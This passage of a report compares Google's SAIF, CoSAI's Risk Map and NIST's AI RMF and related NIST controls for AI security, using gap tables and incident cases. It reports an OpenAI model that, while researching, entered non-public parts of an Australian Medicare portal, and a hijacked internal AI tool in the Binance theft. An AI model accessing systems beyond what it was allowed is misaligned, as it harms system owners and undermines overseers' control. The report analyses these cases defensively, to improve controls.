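| Agent Credential Isolation | MEASURE 2.10 | GOVERN 6.2 |
| Agent Execution Bounds | MEASURE 2.6 | MANAGE 2.1 |
| Agent Integrity Management | None | MAP 3.4, MEASURE 2.9 |
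| Agent Permissions | None | MEASURE 2.11, GOVERN 6.2 |
| Model and Data Integrity Management | None | MEASURE 2.3 |

By this count, the two linked items share a subject in only five of the 15 links. Another analyst might classify one or two links differently, but most would probably still connect items on different subjects. Sharing a subject is also a low standard, since two of the five links pair a defence with MEASURE 2.7, which is about evaluating and documenting security and resilience.

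The best link is between Agent Inventory Management and GOVERN 1.6, because both call for an inventory. The link is partial, since GOVERN 1.6 covers all AI systems, not only agents.

MAP 3.4 accounts for four of the ten mismatches. It covers the proficiency of the people who operate or work with an AI system, and relevant technical standards and certifications. A hospital could register every agent it runs without teaching its staff anything about them. Inter-Component Transport Security requires the digital certificates that software uses to prove its identity, which are different from the certifications in MAP 3.4.

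The link between Agent Execution Bounds and MANAGE 2.1 may have a similar cause. MANAGE 2.1 is about the resources an organisation needs to manage risks, such as staff and money, whereas the control limits the computing resources an agent can consume. MANAGE 2.4 would be a better match, because it covers switching off systems that depart from their intended use, such as an agent that repeats the same search 5,000 times. The link uses the correct code, MG-2.1, which suggests that CoSAI no longer follows its own key.

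Agent Permissions has the same fairness link that Application Access Management used to have. A link to MAP 3.3, which covers specifying and documenting an application's scope, would be more useful as a precondition, because a company has to decide what its email assistant is for before it can decide whether the assistant needs permission to send invoices.

Only two of the eight controls, Agent Permissions and Model and Data Integrity Management, are among Google's original 24. Together they have three links to the AI RMF, none of which connects a control to an item on the same subject. An organisation mapping Google's own version of SAIF therefore cannot safely copy any of the Risk Map's AI RMF links.

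The mapping omits some obvious links, including Red Teaming to MEASURE 2.7 and Incident Response Management to MANAGE 4.3. CoSAI explains that an empty field means the working group was uncertain or found no clear match, so an empty field isn't evidence that the AI RMF doesn't cover the subject.

### How far CoSAI's caveats excuse the errors

The working group calls the links in its mapping a best-effort first attempt, says that no framework's owner has endorsed them, and warns that some are approximate or open to other interpretations. It also invites corrections and suggests adding confidence scores. These caveats are sensible and fairly cover a link such as the one from adversarial testing to MEASURE 2.6, where the two subjects are close.

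They don't excuse linking access control to fairness. MEASURE 2.11 is a single sentence, and anyone who read it beside the control would see the problem. The working group evidently missed this when it checked the mapping against the frameworks' documentation.

The caveats are also easy to miss because the front page of the collection doesn't repeat them. There, CoSAI says that the mappings let organisations align its risks and controls with "existing security standards and compliance requirements", and that software validates the references automatically. Such software can catch a code in the wrong format or a reference to a control that doesn't exist, but it would accept MS-2.11, a valid code, even when the link makes no sense.

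An organisation can still use the Risk Map's control descriptions, which are often more detailed than Google's, and treat its AI RMF links as suggestions to check against NIST's wording. Anyone who finds a mistake can report it on GitHub.

### Comparing frameworks by function

In a crosswalk for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, West, Hubbard and Friedman compare frameworks under the AI RMF's four functions, which avoids the problem of matching individual subcategories. They distinguish operational frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify, from broader governance documents, such as the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Their executive summary doesn't mention SAIF.

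SAIF's contents could be sorted in the same way. Its governance controls would mostly go under Govern, its list of risks under Map, its red teaming under Measure, and its filters, access limits and incident response under Manage. Sorting into four functions is much easier than choosing among 72 subcategories, and two analysts would probably agree on most of the placements. But the result would be too coarse for a gap analysis. A hospital could count seven controls under Manage and still not notice that it has no plan for telling patients about an incident, which is part of MANAGE 4.3.

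Sorting controls by function first works better. If CoSAI's working group had done this, it would have put login restrictions under Manage and looked for a match among that function's 13 subcategories, none of which is specifically about fairness.

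## Where the frameworks overlap and what they leave out

SAIF and the AI RMF overlap most on keeping inventories, testing systems and tracking risks. They overlap much less on suppliers than a quick reading suggests. The table compares SAIF's six groups of controls with the 17 AI RMF subcategories that bear on security and five others. The matches are this report's interpretation, not a published mapping, and another analyst would mark some of them differently.

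A match is rated strong if carrying out the SAIF controls would produce most of the evidence for the outcome, partial if it would produce some, and none if it would produce hardly any. For subcategories that cover every kind of risk, such as MEASURE 3.1, the rating is based only on security and privacy.

| SAIF group | AI RMF subcategory | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MAP 4.1 (risks of components) | Partial | Google wants permission for training data, but not a review of the legal risks of bought-in software |
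| Data | MEASURE 2.10 (privacy) | Partial | The controls reduce privacy risk but don't examine how much remains |
| Infrastructure | GOVERN 1.6 (inventory) | Strong | Both call for an inventory, although NIST also wants resources to maintain it |
| Infrastructure | MAP 4.2 (controls for components) | Partial | Access limits and integrity checks are such controls, but staff still have to document them |
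| Infrastructure | MANAGE 3.1 (third-party resources) | Partial | Integrity checks cover a supplier's files but not its conduct |
| Infrastructure | MANAGE 3.2 (pre-trained models) | Partial | An integrity check shows that a model has changed, not whether it has become less secure |
| Model | MEASURE 2.6 (safety) | Partial | Adversarial tests can uncover dangerous behaviour but don't show that a system fails safely |
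| Model | MEASURE 2.7 (security and resilience) | Partial | Adversarial testing is an evaluation, but filters are defences |
| Application | MEASURE 2.4 (monitoring) | Partial | Agent Observability produces records, but only for agents, and someone has to read them |
| Application | MANAGE 2.4 (switching off) | None | Users can refuse an action, but no control requires a way to switch the system off |
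| Assurance | GOVERN 4.3 (testing, incidents, sharing) | Strong | The controls include testing and detection, though not information sharing |
| Assurance | MEASURE 2.7 (security and resilience) | Strong | Red teaming and vulnerability tests evaluate security, and incident drills can test recovery |
| Assurance | MANAGE 2.3 (unknown risks) | Partial | Incident response deals with incidents, but a new risk can come to light without one |
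| Assurance | MANAGE 4.1 (plan after deployment) | Partial | The controls include incident response but not user feedback, appeals or retirement |
| Assurance | MANAGE 4.3 (telling people) | Partial | Staff manage the incident but don't have to tell the people affected |
| Governance | MEASURE 3.1 (tracking risks) | Strong | Risk Governance also involves recording, measuring and monitoring risks |
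| Governance | GOVERN 6.1 (third-party policies) | None | The policies are for employees and users, not suppliers |
| Governance | GOVERN 6.2 (supplier failure) | None | No control calls for a fallback if a supplier's system fails |
| Governance | GOVERN 2.2 (training) | Strong | Both call for staff training, although NIST includes partners |
| Governance | MANAGE 1.1 (whether to proceed) | Partial | Product Governance can stop an insecure product but doesn't ask whether it achieves its purpose |
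| All six | MEASURE 2.9 (explanation) | None | Logs of an agent's steps don't explain or validate the model |
| All six | MEASURE 2.11 (fairness) | None | No control evaluates bias |
| All six | GOVERN 5.1 (outside feedback) | None | No control collects the views of people outside the team |

Of the 17 security subcategories, four have a strong match in SAIF, ten have a partial match and three have none. These counts use the better of the two results for MEASURE 2.7. If a strong match counts as 1 and a partial match as 0.5, SAIF covers 53% of the subcategories. That figure would be 38% if a partial match counted as 0.25, and 68% if it counted as 0.75.

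Coverage in the other direction would be much lower, because an organisation could achieve every outcome in the AI RMF's Core without installing a prompt filter or checking a hash.

### Subjects that both frameworks cover

Both frameworks call for an inventory. NIST's GOVERN 1.6 covers AI systems, so a hospital could list its appointment chatbot as one entry. SAIF's inventory covers the data, code, models and tools inside the system, so the hospital would also list the rented model and the patient leaflets that the chatbot searches. One spreadsheet can serve both frameworks if it links each system to its components.

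Google is more specific about how to test, asking organisations to attack their own systems. NIST asks more about the quality of the tests. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation documents the risks that it can't or won't measure, and under MEASURE 2.13 it evaluates whether its tests and metrics work. That evaluation matters when a red team has found nothing for a year, because the system may be secure or the team may be poor at attacking it. A manager could check by planting a known weakness and seeing whether the team finds it.

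SAIF defines incident response more narrowly than the NIST framework does. Curry and Beanish describe the control as managing the response to "AI security and privacy incidents". If a software update made the hospital's chatbot book everyone an hour late, MANAGE 4.3 would apply because it covers errors as well as incidents. SAIF's control would apply only if the mistake also exposed private data or left the chatbot open to attack.

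The overlap between the frameworks is weakest on third parties. None of SAIF's 24 controls is about managing suppliers. SAIF covers them only indirectly, through the inventory, integrity checks, the choice of safe tools and the risk of an insecure integrated component. A hospital could carry out all 17 controls for model consumers without asking who at its supplier can read patients' chats, or what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt. Six of the AI RMF's subcategories would lead it to these kinds of questions.

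The governance items also differ in whose risk they cover. In SAIF, Risk Governance covers the remaining risk to AI "in your organization". Under MANAGE 1.4, an organisation documents the remaining risks to its system's users and buyers. If a firm sells a fraud-detection model to banks, theft of the model's weights mainly harms the firm, while a weakness that lets disguised payments through mainly harms the banks. A risk register built only around the firm's own losses could leave out that weakness.

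### What only SAIF specifies

None of the 72 subcategories in the NIST framework's Core mentions model weights, prompts or agents. The Core names only broad types of security control, such as "detective" and "recovery" controls, and lists them among the options for handling trade-offs. SAIF, by contrast, calls for restricting access to weights, checking the integrity of models and data, filtering input and output, and limiting what agents can do.

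NIST's companion documents fill part of this gap. The explanation of MEASURE 2.7, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, lists theft of models and training data as a common concern, and the Generative AI Profile includes an action on stolen weights. But these documents mostly suggest what to assess, while NIST's planned overlays will contain detailed controls.

MANAGE 1.3 in the NIST framework lets an organisation respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. A company could record that any of its 200 engineers might copy its model weights, accept the risk, and still satisfy MANAGE 1.3. An analyst using SAIF, however, would report a missing control.

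Specific wording can also help a company find a gap that it would miss with a general outcome. SAIF's access control covers weights "in storage and in production use", so encrypting the stored file is not enough. While a model is running, its weights are in memory, where the computer's administrator may be able to read them. Curry and Beanish recommend hardware that keeps memory encrypted for highly sensitive models, and a setting that requires Google's staff to ask for approval before they access a customer's data. A company that had only documented an evaluation of its storage might never have considered either measure.

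### What only the AI RMF covers

Curry and Beanish's paper presents fairness and explainability as features of Google's products, such as a tool that shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. No SAIF control requires an organisation to use them. The AI RMF has a subcategory for each, MEASURE 2.11 for fairness and MEASURE 2.9 for explainability.

These subjects matter even to an organisation interested only in security, because security measures can themselves be unfair. Suppose the hospital's filter against prompt injection blocks 1% of messages in English and 12% in Polish, because its developers tested it mainly in English. The filter would look excellent in a security report. The hospital would discover the problem only if it compared error rates between groups of patients, a comparison that belongs under MEASURE 2.11.

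The AI RMF refers to affected communities throughout. GOVERN 5.1 covers feedback from people outside the team, and MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for users and communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. The Generative AI Profile adds an action (GV-1.3-004 in the Secure Controls Framework's copy) to ask communities which uses are unacceptable. Outside reports also help security. A patient who sees someone else's appointment may notice a leak before any monitoring software does, but needs somewhere to report it.

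The AI RMF also has organisations decide whether a system should exist. NIST expects an organisation to know enough after the Map function for a first "go/no-go decision", which it revisits under MANAGE 1.1 with test results. Under MANAGE 2.1, it should also consider viable alternatives without AI. This may be the most valuable security advice in either framework. A hospital that replaced its chatbot with an ordinary web form would eliminate the chatbot's prompt injection risk, and patients might find the form acceptable. SAIF's Product Governance could delay an insecure chatbot, but no SAIF control would lead an organisation to consider replacing it with a form.

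GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 both mention demographic diversity, so the revision that the White House ordered could change them.

### Gaps in both frameworks

Neither framework sets a pass mark for testing an AI system. The AI RMF leaves each organisation to set its own limits, and SAIF's control definitions contain no thresholds. Curry and Beanish describe a Google tool that does apply one: it can block software unless a scan finds "no critical vulnerabilities". But that scan checks for known flaws in ordinary software, so a chatbot that follows every injected instruction could pass it.

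NIST's latest work on testing is unlikely to supply the missing numbers. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, open for comment until 6 October (NIST, 2026), sets out a four-stage method for designing evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says the aim is for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones. That is sensible, since a failure rate that is tolerable in a film recommender would be alarming in a hospital. It also means that customers who are told a supplier's model passed still have to ask what criteria the supplier used.

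The frameworks also don't specify how strong protection must be against a given attacker. SAIF's Threat Detection covers "internal or external attacks", which distinguishes attackers by location, not capability. Limiting access to four engineers would stop a curious colleague from copying a model, but would do little against a government that controlled one of those engineers' laptops. Two companies that face different attackers could both say that they restrict access to weights, though one might need only passwords and the other separate computers with no internet connection. An organisation can specify the attacker in its own requirement, for instance "a criminal group that controls one employee's computer".

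The third omission is groups of interacting agents, which no item in the Core covers. Curry and Beanish mention tools for building teams of agents and a protocol that lets agents from different companies communicate, and they recommend following the protocol's security guidance. But SAIF's control definitions deal with the permissions, approvals and records of a single agent.

Giving each agent only the permissions it needs is not enough when agents can pass work to each other. Suppose a company has one agent that can read invoices but not send email, and another that can send email but not read invoices. If the first can pass text to the second, an attacker who deceives the first may still get an invoice out of the company. An analyst would have to examine the permissions of the whole group, including what each agent can send to the others. CoSAI's additions to SAIF, such as secure connections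 between components, help to show which agent sent a message, but they don't show whether that agent should have sent it.

Other frameworks may contain measures that these two lack. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a free database of 2,206 measures from 47 documents, including the Generative AI Profile. The initiative screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. Users can filter the measures by risk, by who carries them out and by stage of development. The database lists proposed measures but does not show whether organisations use them or whether they work. It also excludes documents about a single risk, which would seem to rule out specialised security frameworks such as SAIF. It is therefore better for finding ideas on governance than for completing a list of technical controls.

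### An audit that put numbers on the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues tried to measure how well the AI RMF works as security guidance. They also audited ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, and a risk toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator.

Five researchers read each document line by line and independently recorded "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They then compared notes and discarded the concerns they couldn't agree on. Agreement on the AI RMF was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. Four experts reviewed a sample of the concerns, mainly the most serious, and a concern in the sample was kept only if at least three experts accepted it.

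Madhavan and colleagues report 78 concerns with the AI RMF: 32 processes without enough detail, 20 ambiguous passages, 16 weaknesses in protecting data and 10 controls that nobody could enforce. They rated 19 concerns as extremely high risk, 30 as high, 26 as medium and three as low. Typical complaints are that the text doesn't define when a system exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance and doesn't make clear how to retire third-party components.

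They then calculated four metrics:

| Metric | Calculation | AI RMF result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average of probability (1 to 5) × severity (1 to 4) | 10.54 out of 20 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each cause's share of the total risk, averaged over the causes | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | Each cause's share of the concerns × its share of the risk, added up | 0.29 |
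| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Concerns at high or extremely high risk ÷ all concerns | 69.23% |

The first metric is a reasonable summary of the researchers' opinions. The other three reveal much less than their names suggest.

A framework's Root Cause Vulnerability Scores are shares of a total, so they add up to 1 and their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. With four causes the average is 0.25, whatever the framework contains. ALTAI's average is higher, at 0.33, only because its concerns had three causes.

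The Attack Vector Potential Index measures how much concerns cluster under one cause. If each cause's share of the risk about equals its share of the concerns, the index is the sum of the squared shares. For the AI RMF, that is (32/78)² + (20/78)² + (16/78)² + (10/78)², or 0.29. The same calculation reproduces the published results for the other two documents, 0.51 and 0.30. The index doesn't measure how exposed anyone is to attack, since a framework with 1,000 grave concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25, while one with a single trivial concern would score 1.

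The gap percentage reported by Madhavan and colleagues is the share of their own concerns about the AI RMF that they considered serious. It attracts the most attention because they present it as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves "unaddressed". Under their formula, a framework with one serious flaw and no others would score 100%. The figure is also uncertain, because it is 69.23% in the main results and 56.41% in the discussion, while the severity ratings give 49 out of 78, or 62.8%. None of the three measures the proportion of AI risks that the AI RMF fails to cover.

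It is also unclear which NIST document the researchers scored. The results table labels it the Playbook, and one of the instructions they criticise, "Archive all system updates", is not in any of the Core's subcategories. If they scored the Playbook, many of their concerns are about optional suggestions.

### Whether missing controls count against the AI RMF

Of the 78 concerns, 52 are that the text is vague or lacks detail. Any outcome framework would do badly on this test, because such frameworks leave out the details by definition. NIST describes the AI RMF as "intended for voluntary use" and doesn't claim that following it makes a system secure.

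Madhavan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that the documents may do what their authors intended, but argue that many organisations use them as security guides anyway. That is a good reason to warn those organisations. A bank that chooses a supplier because the supplier "follows the AI RMF" may wrongly assume that it restricts access to its models, but that mistake lies in how the bank uses the framework.

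A fairer test of an outcome is whether an organisation could achieve it and still suffer the harm it is meant to prevent. MEASURE 2.7 does poorly on this test because a company with an insecure system can meet it. NIST could fix this without prescribing any controls by requiring organisations to demonstrate that their systems are secure, as it does for safety in MEASURE 2.6.

An audit of a framework's wording can't show how much security it provides. Madhavan and colleagues assumed that organisations would implement each document perfectly, and they did not test any systems. A study could measure security more directly by giving some organisations the AI RMF, others SAIF and others neither, then having the same red team attack all of them a year later. It would be expensive, and the organisations would need to be similar at the start.

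### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Real incidents offer an easier way to test a framework, although a few cases can't show how often it helps. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model accessed both public and non-public files.

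The direct harm seems to have been limited. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the model had been researching healthcare costs, and that OpenAI says it reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that it accessed personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said it wrote files to a government server, which OpenAI's published account did not confirm. In November, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age) reported that Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

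Much of the anger was about the delay. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on other news reports and OpenAI's account, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, roughly 58 passed before OpenAI noticed and about 26 passed afterwards, so detection was the larger problem.

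The incident would fall under SAIF's rogue actions risk. The Agent Permissions control would have required OpenAI to limit the model to the tools and actions it needed for its research. This is harder than limiting an email assistant, because a research agent has to visit websites that its developer doesn't control. Agent Observability would have required records of what the model did. OpenAI evidently had some, since it found the breach by reviewing past activity, but the control doesn't specify how soon anyone must read them. Records also have to be kept long enough to cover the breach. According to Curry and Beanish, one of Google's inventory tools keeps 35 days of changes, which would be too short for a breach discovered after 58 days.

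Two features of SAIF fit the case badly. Google assigns the agent controls to model consumers, but OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training and evaluation, which is a model creator's work. A company that read only the creators' list would miss Agent Permissions. Threat Detection covers attacks on an organisation's own AI, infrastructure and products, but in this case the organisation's AI broke into someone else's systems.

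The AI RMF has a similar gap. MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring when a system is "in production", so it may not cover a model that is still in training or under evaluation. The closest item, action GV-1.3-003 in the Generative AI Profile, recommends that developers of highly capable models establish a test plan and a response policy in advance, and periodically evaluate whether a model may misuse offensive cyber capabilities. That would encourage developers to find out what their models can do, but it doesn't cover how to contain a model during the tests.

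NIST's MANAGE 4.3 covers telling people about incidents but sets no deadline, so an email sent 84 days later arguably complies. SAIF's incident response control doesn't mention telling outsiders. A developer that wanted a stricter standard could write its own: "Staff review every agent's unexpected outside connections within a day, and tell the owner of any affected system within three days of finding a problem."

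The agency that ran the website was not using AI in this case, so ordinary web security, rather than either framework, would have had to protect its portal. But the agency was slow to respond too. According to Bot Mutiny's timeline, staff read the email on 11 September, alerted Australia's cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found evidence of delays in government emails and texts. Sharing information about incidents, as GOVERN 4.3 recommends, works only if the recipient has someone ready to act on it.

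### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The campaign began in June and involved the computers of three software engineers, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the hackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools. Futurism's report on the investigation in November described the tool as hijacked.

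The table lists the items that would have applied to the tool. Here, "required" means what an organisation following the frameworks would have had to do.

| Item | What it would have required | Limitation in this case |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6, and SAIF's inventory | A record of the tool, even though only employees used it | A list doesn't restrict what the tool can do |
| MAP 4.2 and MEASURE 2.7 | Documented controls for the tool and an evaluation of its security | The evaluation could omit a compromised employee if nobody had recorded that risk |
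| Agent Permissions | Access only to the systems and actions the tool needed | An engineer's tool may need fairly broad access |
| Agent User Control | The user's approval before the tool changed data or acted for them | Hackers in control of the user's computer could approve it themselves |
| Agent Observability and Threat Detection | Records of the tool's actions and alerts about attacks | Actions from a real employee's account can look normal |
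| MANAGE 2.4 | Named people able to switch the tool off | Switching it off would not stop transfers by other means |

The agent controls in the table apply only if the tool could take actions as well as answer questions. Google's wording of Agent User Control also assumes that the user is the rightful one. If hackers had taken over an employee's computer, the company would need a second person to approve the tool's actions on a different device. This gap is a practical consequence of the frameworks not specifying how capable an attacker to plan for. A control that works against a careless employee or a malicious email can fail against a well-resourced attacker such as North Korea, which the FBI has blamed for this theft.

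Response time mattered as well. AsiaOne reported that the hackers were still removing cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to freeze withdrawals. MANAGE 4.1 and SAIF's incident response control both call for a response process, but neither sets a time limit. Curry and Beanish recommend automating common steps, such as isolating a compromised machine or revoking a user's credentials. An exchange could also require that staff be able to halt all withdrawals within five minutes, at any hour, and test this in drills.

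Most of the attack was outside the scope of both frameworks. Fake job interviews, infected laptops and limits on withdrawals are matters for general security. Ori Segal, a security executive, similarly argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A company could apply every SAIF control to its AI tools and still lose money in much the same way if its ordinary security were weak.

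Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It is also spending more on AI-based detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Better detection could shorten the next attack, but it would not limit what someone who controls an engineer's computer can do with an internal tool. To limit that, Binance would have to review the tool's permissions.

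## NIST documents that supply detailed security controls

A bank might learn from an AI RMF gap analysis that it has never tested how easily someone could steal its fraud-detection model. It would then have to choose controls to add, but the AI RMF doesn't name any. SAIF does, but describes them only briefly. For example, Google advises restricting access to models without specifying which staff and programs need accounts or how often to review those accounts. Most organisations therefore need a more detailed source as well.

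NIST has several documents that supply detailed security controls. In its FAQ about them, NIST says organisations can use its general process for managing security risk alongside the AI RMF, because the security of an AI system is closely tied to the ordinary computers it runs on.

| Document | What it contains | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | A catalogue of security and privacy controls for any computer system | Final |
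| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Controls from the catalogue, adjusted for AI | An outline for one of five uses |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | General security outcomes, ranked by their importance for AI | Preliminary draft |
| SP 800-218A | Practices for developing generative AI securely | Final |
| AI 100-2 | A classification of attacks on AI | Final, with a successor in draft |

The overlays and the Cyber AI Profile would help most with a gap analysis, but NIST hasn't finished either.

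### How an overlay adjusts the catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, contains controls against hostile attacks, human error, natural disasters and other threats. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets, as in SC-07(10), marks an enhancement, which adds to a basic control. Some controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans for vulnerabilities. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starter sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

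An overlay adapts this general catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the people who write an overlay can:

- select controls from the catalogue
- modify a control to deal with a particular risk
- add guidance on how to carry it out
- fill in the blanks.

The overlays are voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

### Five uses of AI and an unfinished series

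NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses that the overlays will cover: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project, now called COSIS, was previously called COSAiS. Predictive AI estimates an outcome from past data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Some systems will need more than one overlay. For example, a hospital's appointment chatbot is generative AI, but it is also an agent if it books appointments itself.

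NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, April to June. When it updated the project page on 20 October, the newest overlay text there was still an outline from January. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

NIST plans to publish the overlays for agents last. A company whose email assistant can send invoices will therefore wait longest for the overlay it most needs. Until that overlay is published, SAIF's agent controls are a better guide.

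### What the January 2026 outline contains

NIST (2026) released the outline for discussion at a workshop. It covers predictive AI in two situations. In the first, a company uses sensor data to predict when its equipment will fail and automatically orders maintenance. In the second, a company uses a model to screen job applicants' CVs, then updates the model based on how the interviews and hires turn out. The second is more exposed to attack because anyone can submit a CV.

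To choose the controls, NIST matches the attacks in AI 100-2 with controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls it assumes an organisation already has, and adjusts controls for each situation. The outline has 11 worked examples and lists 48 more controls and enhancements that NIST may include. Many of the 48 resemble SAIF's controls, such as input validation, output filtering and integrity checks. An AI team could easily overlook others, such as automatic voltage control.

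All 11 examples add guidance, but only one fills in a blank, and none changes the wording of the control itself. The one that does is RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, which leaves blank how often to scan. NIST says to scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses according to risk. An auditor can easily check the first two. For example, if a company retrained its model substantially in March, it should have a scan from shortly afterwards. The third lets the company decide how often to scan, as the catalogue already did.

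The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. That is a lot to expect of a small clinic, because the baseline contains more than 200 controls and enhancements. Five of the 11 examples are in the baseline, so an organisation that meets it would only have to extend those five to its AI, but it would have to introduce the other six.

The overlay will also include some enhancements without the basic controls they depend on. For example, SC-07(10), which aims to prevent anyone from taking data out of a system, builds on SC-07, which protects the system's boundary. A company that treated the overlay as a complete list could look for stolen data leaving its network without first securing the network.

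The moderate baseline is too weak for some systems. NIST uses "moderate" for breaches that would do serious harm and "high" for severe or catastrophic harm. An AI system that controls a water company's pumps might well belong in the "high" category. NIST says it will revisit the assumption of a moderate baseline in response to feedback.

Each example ends with codes for the attacks it addresses, and at least one code looks wrong. The denial-of-service example lists only model extraction, which copies a model instead of overloading it. Analysts should rely on the guidance rather than the codes.

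### Least privilege, from the catalogue to the overlay

Under AC-06 (Least Privilege) in the catalogue, an organisation gives users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The control is in the moderate baseline, so the company that screens CVs should already apply it to its staff and ordinary software.

The outline keeps that requirement and adds guidance that the company should work out the minimum access for its models and data pipelines as well as for people. NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and any agent that monitors it, with each account limited to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The control applies throughout the system's life, and NIST expects the permissions to change over that time.

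For the CV-screening company, the permissions might look like this:

| Identity | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Read approved past applications and hiring results, save a new version of the model | Replace the model in use |
| Screening service | Read new CVs and the model in use, save scores | Read or change the training data, change the model |
| Monitoring agent | Read scores and logs | Change anything except its own alerts |
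| Release manager | Put a tested version into use | Change the training data |

An applicant who sends in a file that exploits a flaw in the screening service could take control of the service and falsify scores, but couldn't alter the training data or replace the model. If all the programs shared one account, the applicant could make those changes too, and the damage would remain after the company fixed the flaw. The outline lists two attacks for AC-06, model poisoning and data poisoning.

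NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities, so a company could decide against them and still say it had followed the guidance. A company that wants a firm rule has to write its own, such as "No account can both change training data and deploy a model."

### How the Cyber AI Profile ranks security outcomes

An organisation with 50 missing controls also needs to know which to work on first. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, take the 106 outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a general guide to security, and rank their importance in three focus areas:

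- Secure: protecting the organisation's own AI systems
- Defend: using AI to improve security, for instance by sorting through alerts
- Thwart: resisting attackers who use AI.

SAIF mostly corresponds to Secure. Thwart matters even to organisations that have no AI, because their staff can still receive convincing phishing emails written with a language model.

A rank of 1 means high priority, 2 means moderate and 3 means "foundational". Megas and colleagues stress that foundational does not mean low, although an outcome ranked 3 still comes after the others. They call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it. Where they found nothing specific to AI, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". In a gap analysis, an organisation can probably reuse evidence from its ordinary security work for those outcomes.

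CSF codes are easy to confuse with those of the AI RMF. Both frameworks have a Govern function and call their smallest outcomes subcategories. For example, GV.RM-02 is a CSF outcome on risk tolerance, while GV-3.2-005 is an action in the Generative AI Profile on threat modelling. A mapping should give the framework's name beside every code.

### One row of the Profile in full

To achieve PR.AA-05, the CSF outcome on access permissions, an organisation sets out permissions in a policy, then manages, enforces and reviews them. The policy should follow least privilege and separation of duties (dividing sensitive tasks so that no one person controls all of them).

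| Part of the row | Rank | What the draft says |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | None | Give AI systems their own permissions and policies, and give agents only the permissions their role requires |
| Secure | 1 | AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so they may need new policies |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins that older rules would miss, but staff should review the permissions of defensive agents periodically |
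| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, and strong access policies matter because attackers can use AI to try to obtain passwords and keys on a large scale |
| SP 800-53 references | None | Twelve controls, including AC-06 |

The row gives the company with the email assistant a good reason to review the assistant's permissions early. It doesn't include details of what the new policies should contain, but an analyst can follow the reference to AC-06 and read the overlay's guidance, even though NIST wrote it for predictive AI.

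Some of the ranks are debatable. Under PR.AA-02, on verifying identities, the draft warns that agents may have access to data their users would not normally have, but it ranks the outcome 3 under Secure and says standard practices apply. An organisation with several agents could reasonably change that rank to 1.

Under PR.DS-10, which covers protecting data in use, a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while running. A hospital that tunes a model on patients' letters should therefore protect the model as carefully as the letters. If the model can also search patients' records, the hospital should consider the sensitivity of those records too.

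The draft describes the AI RMF in its introduction but doesn't yet include it among the references in its tables. NIST is revising the AI RMF, so Megas and colleagues plan to add it in a later version of the draft. Until then, analysts have to link the two documents themselves.

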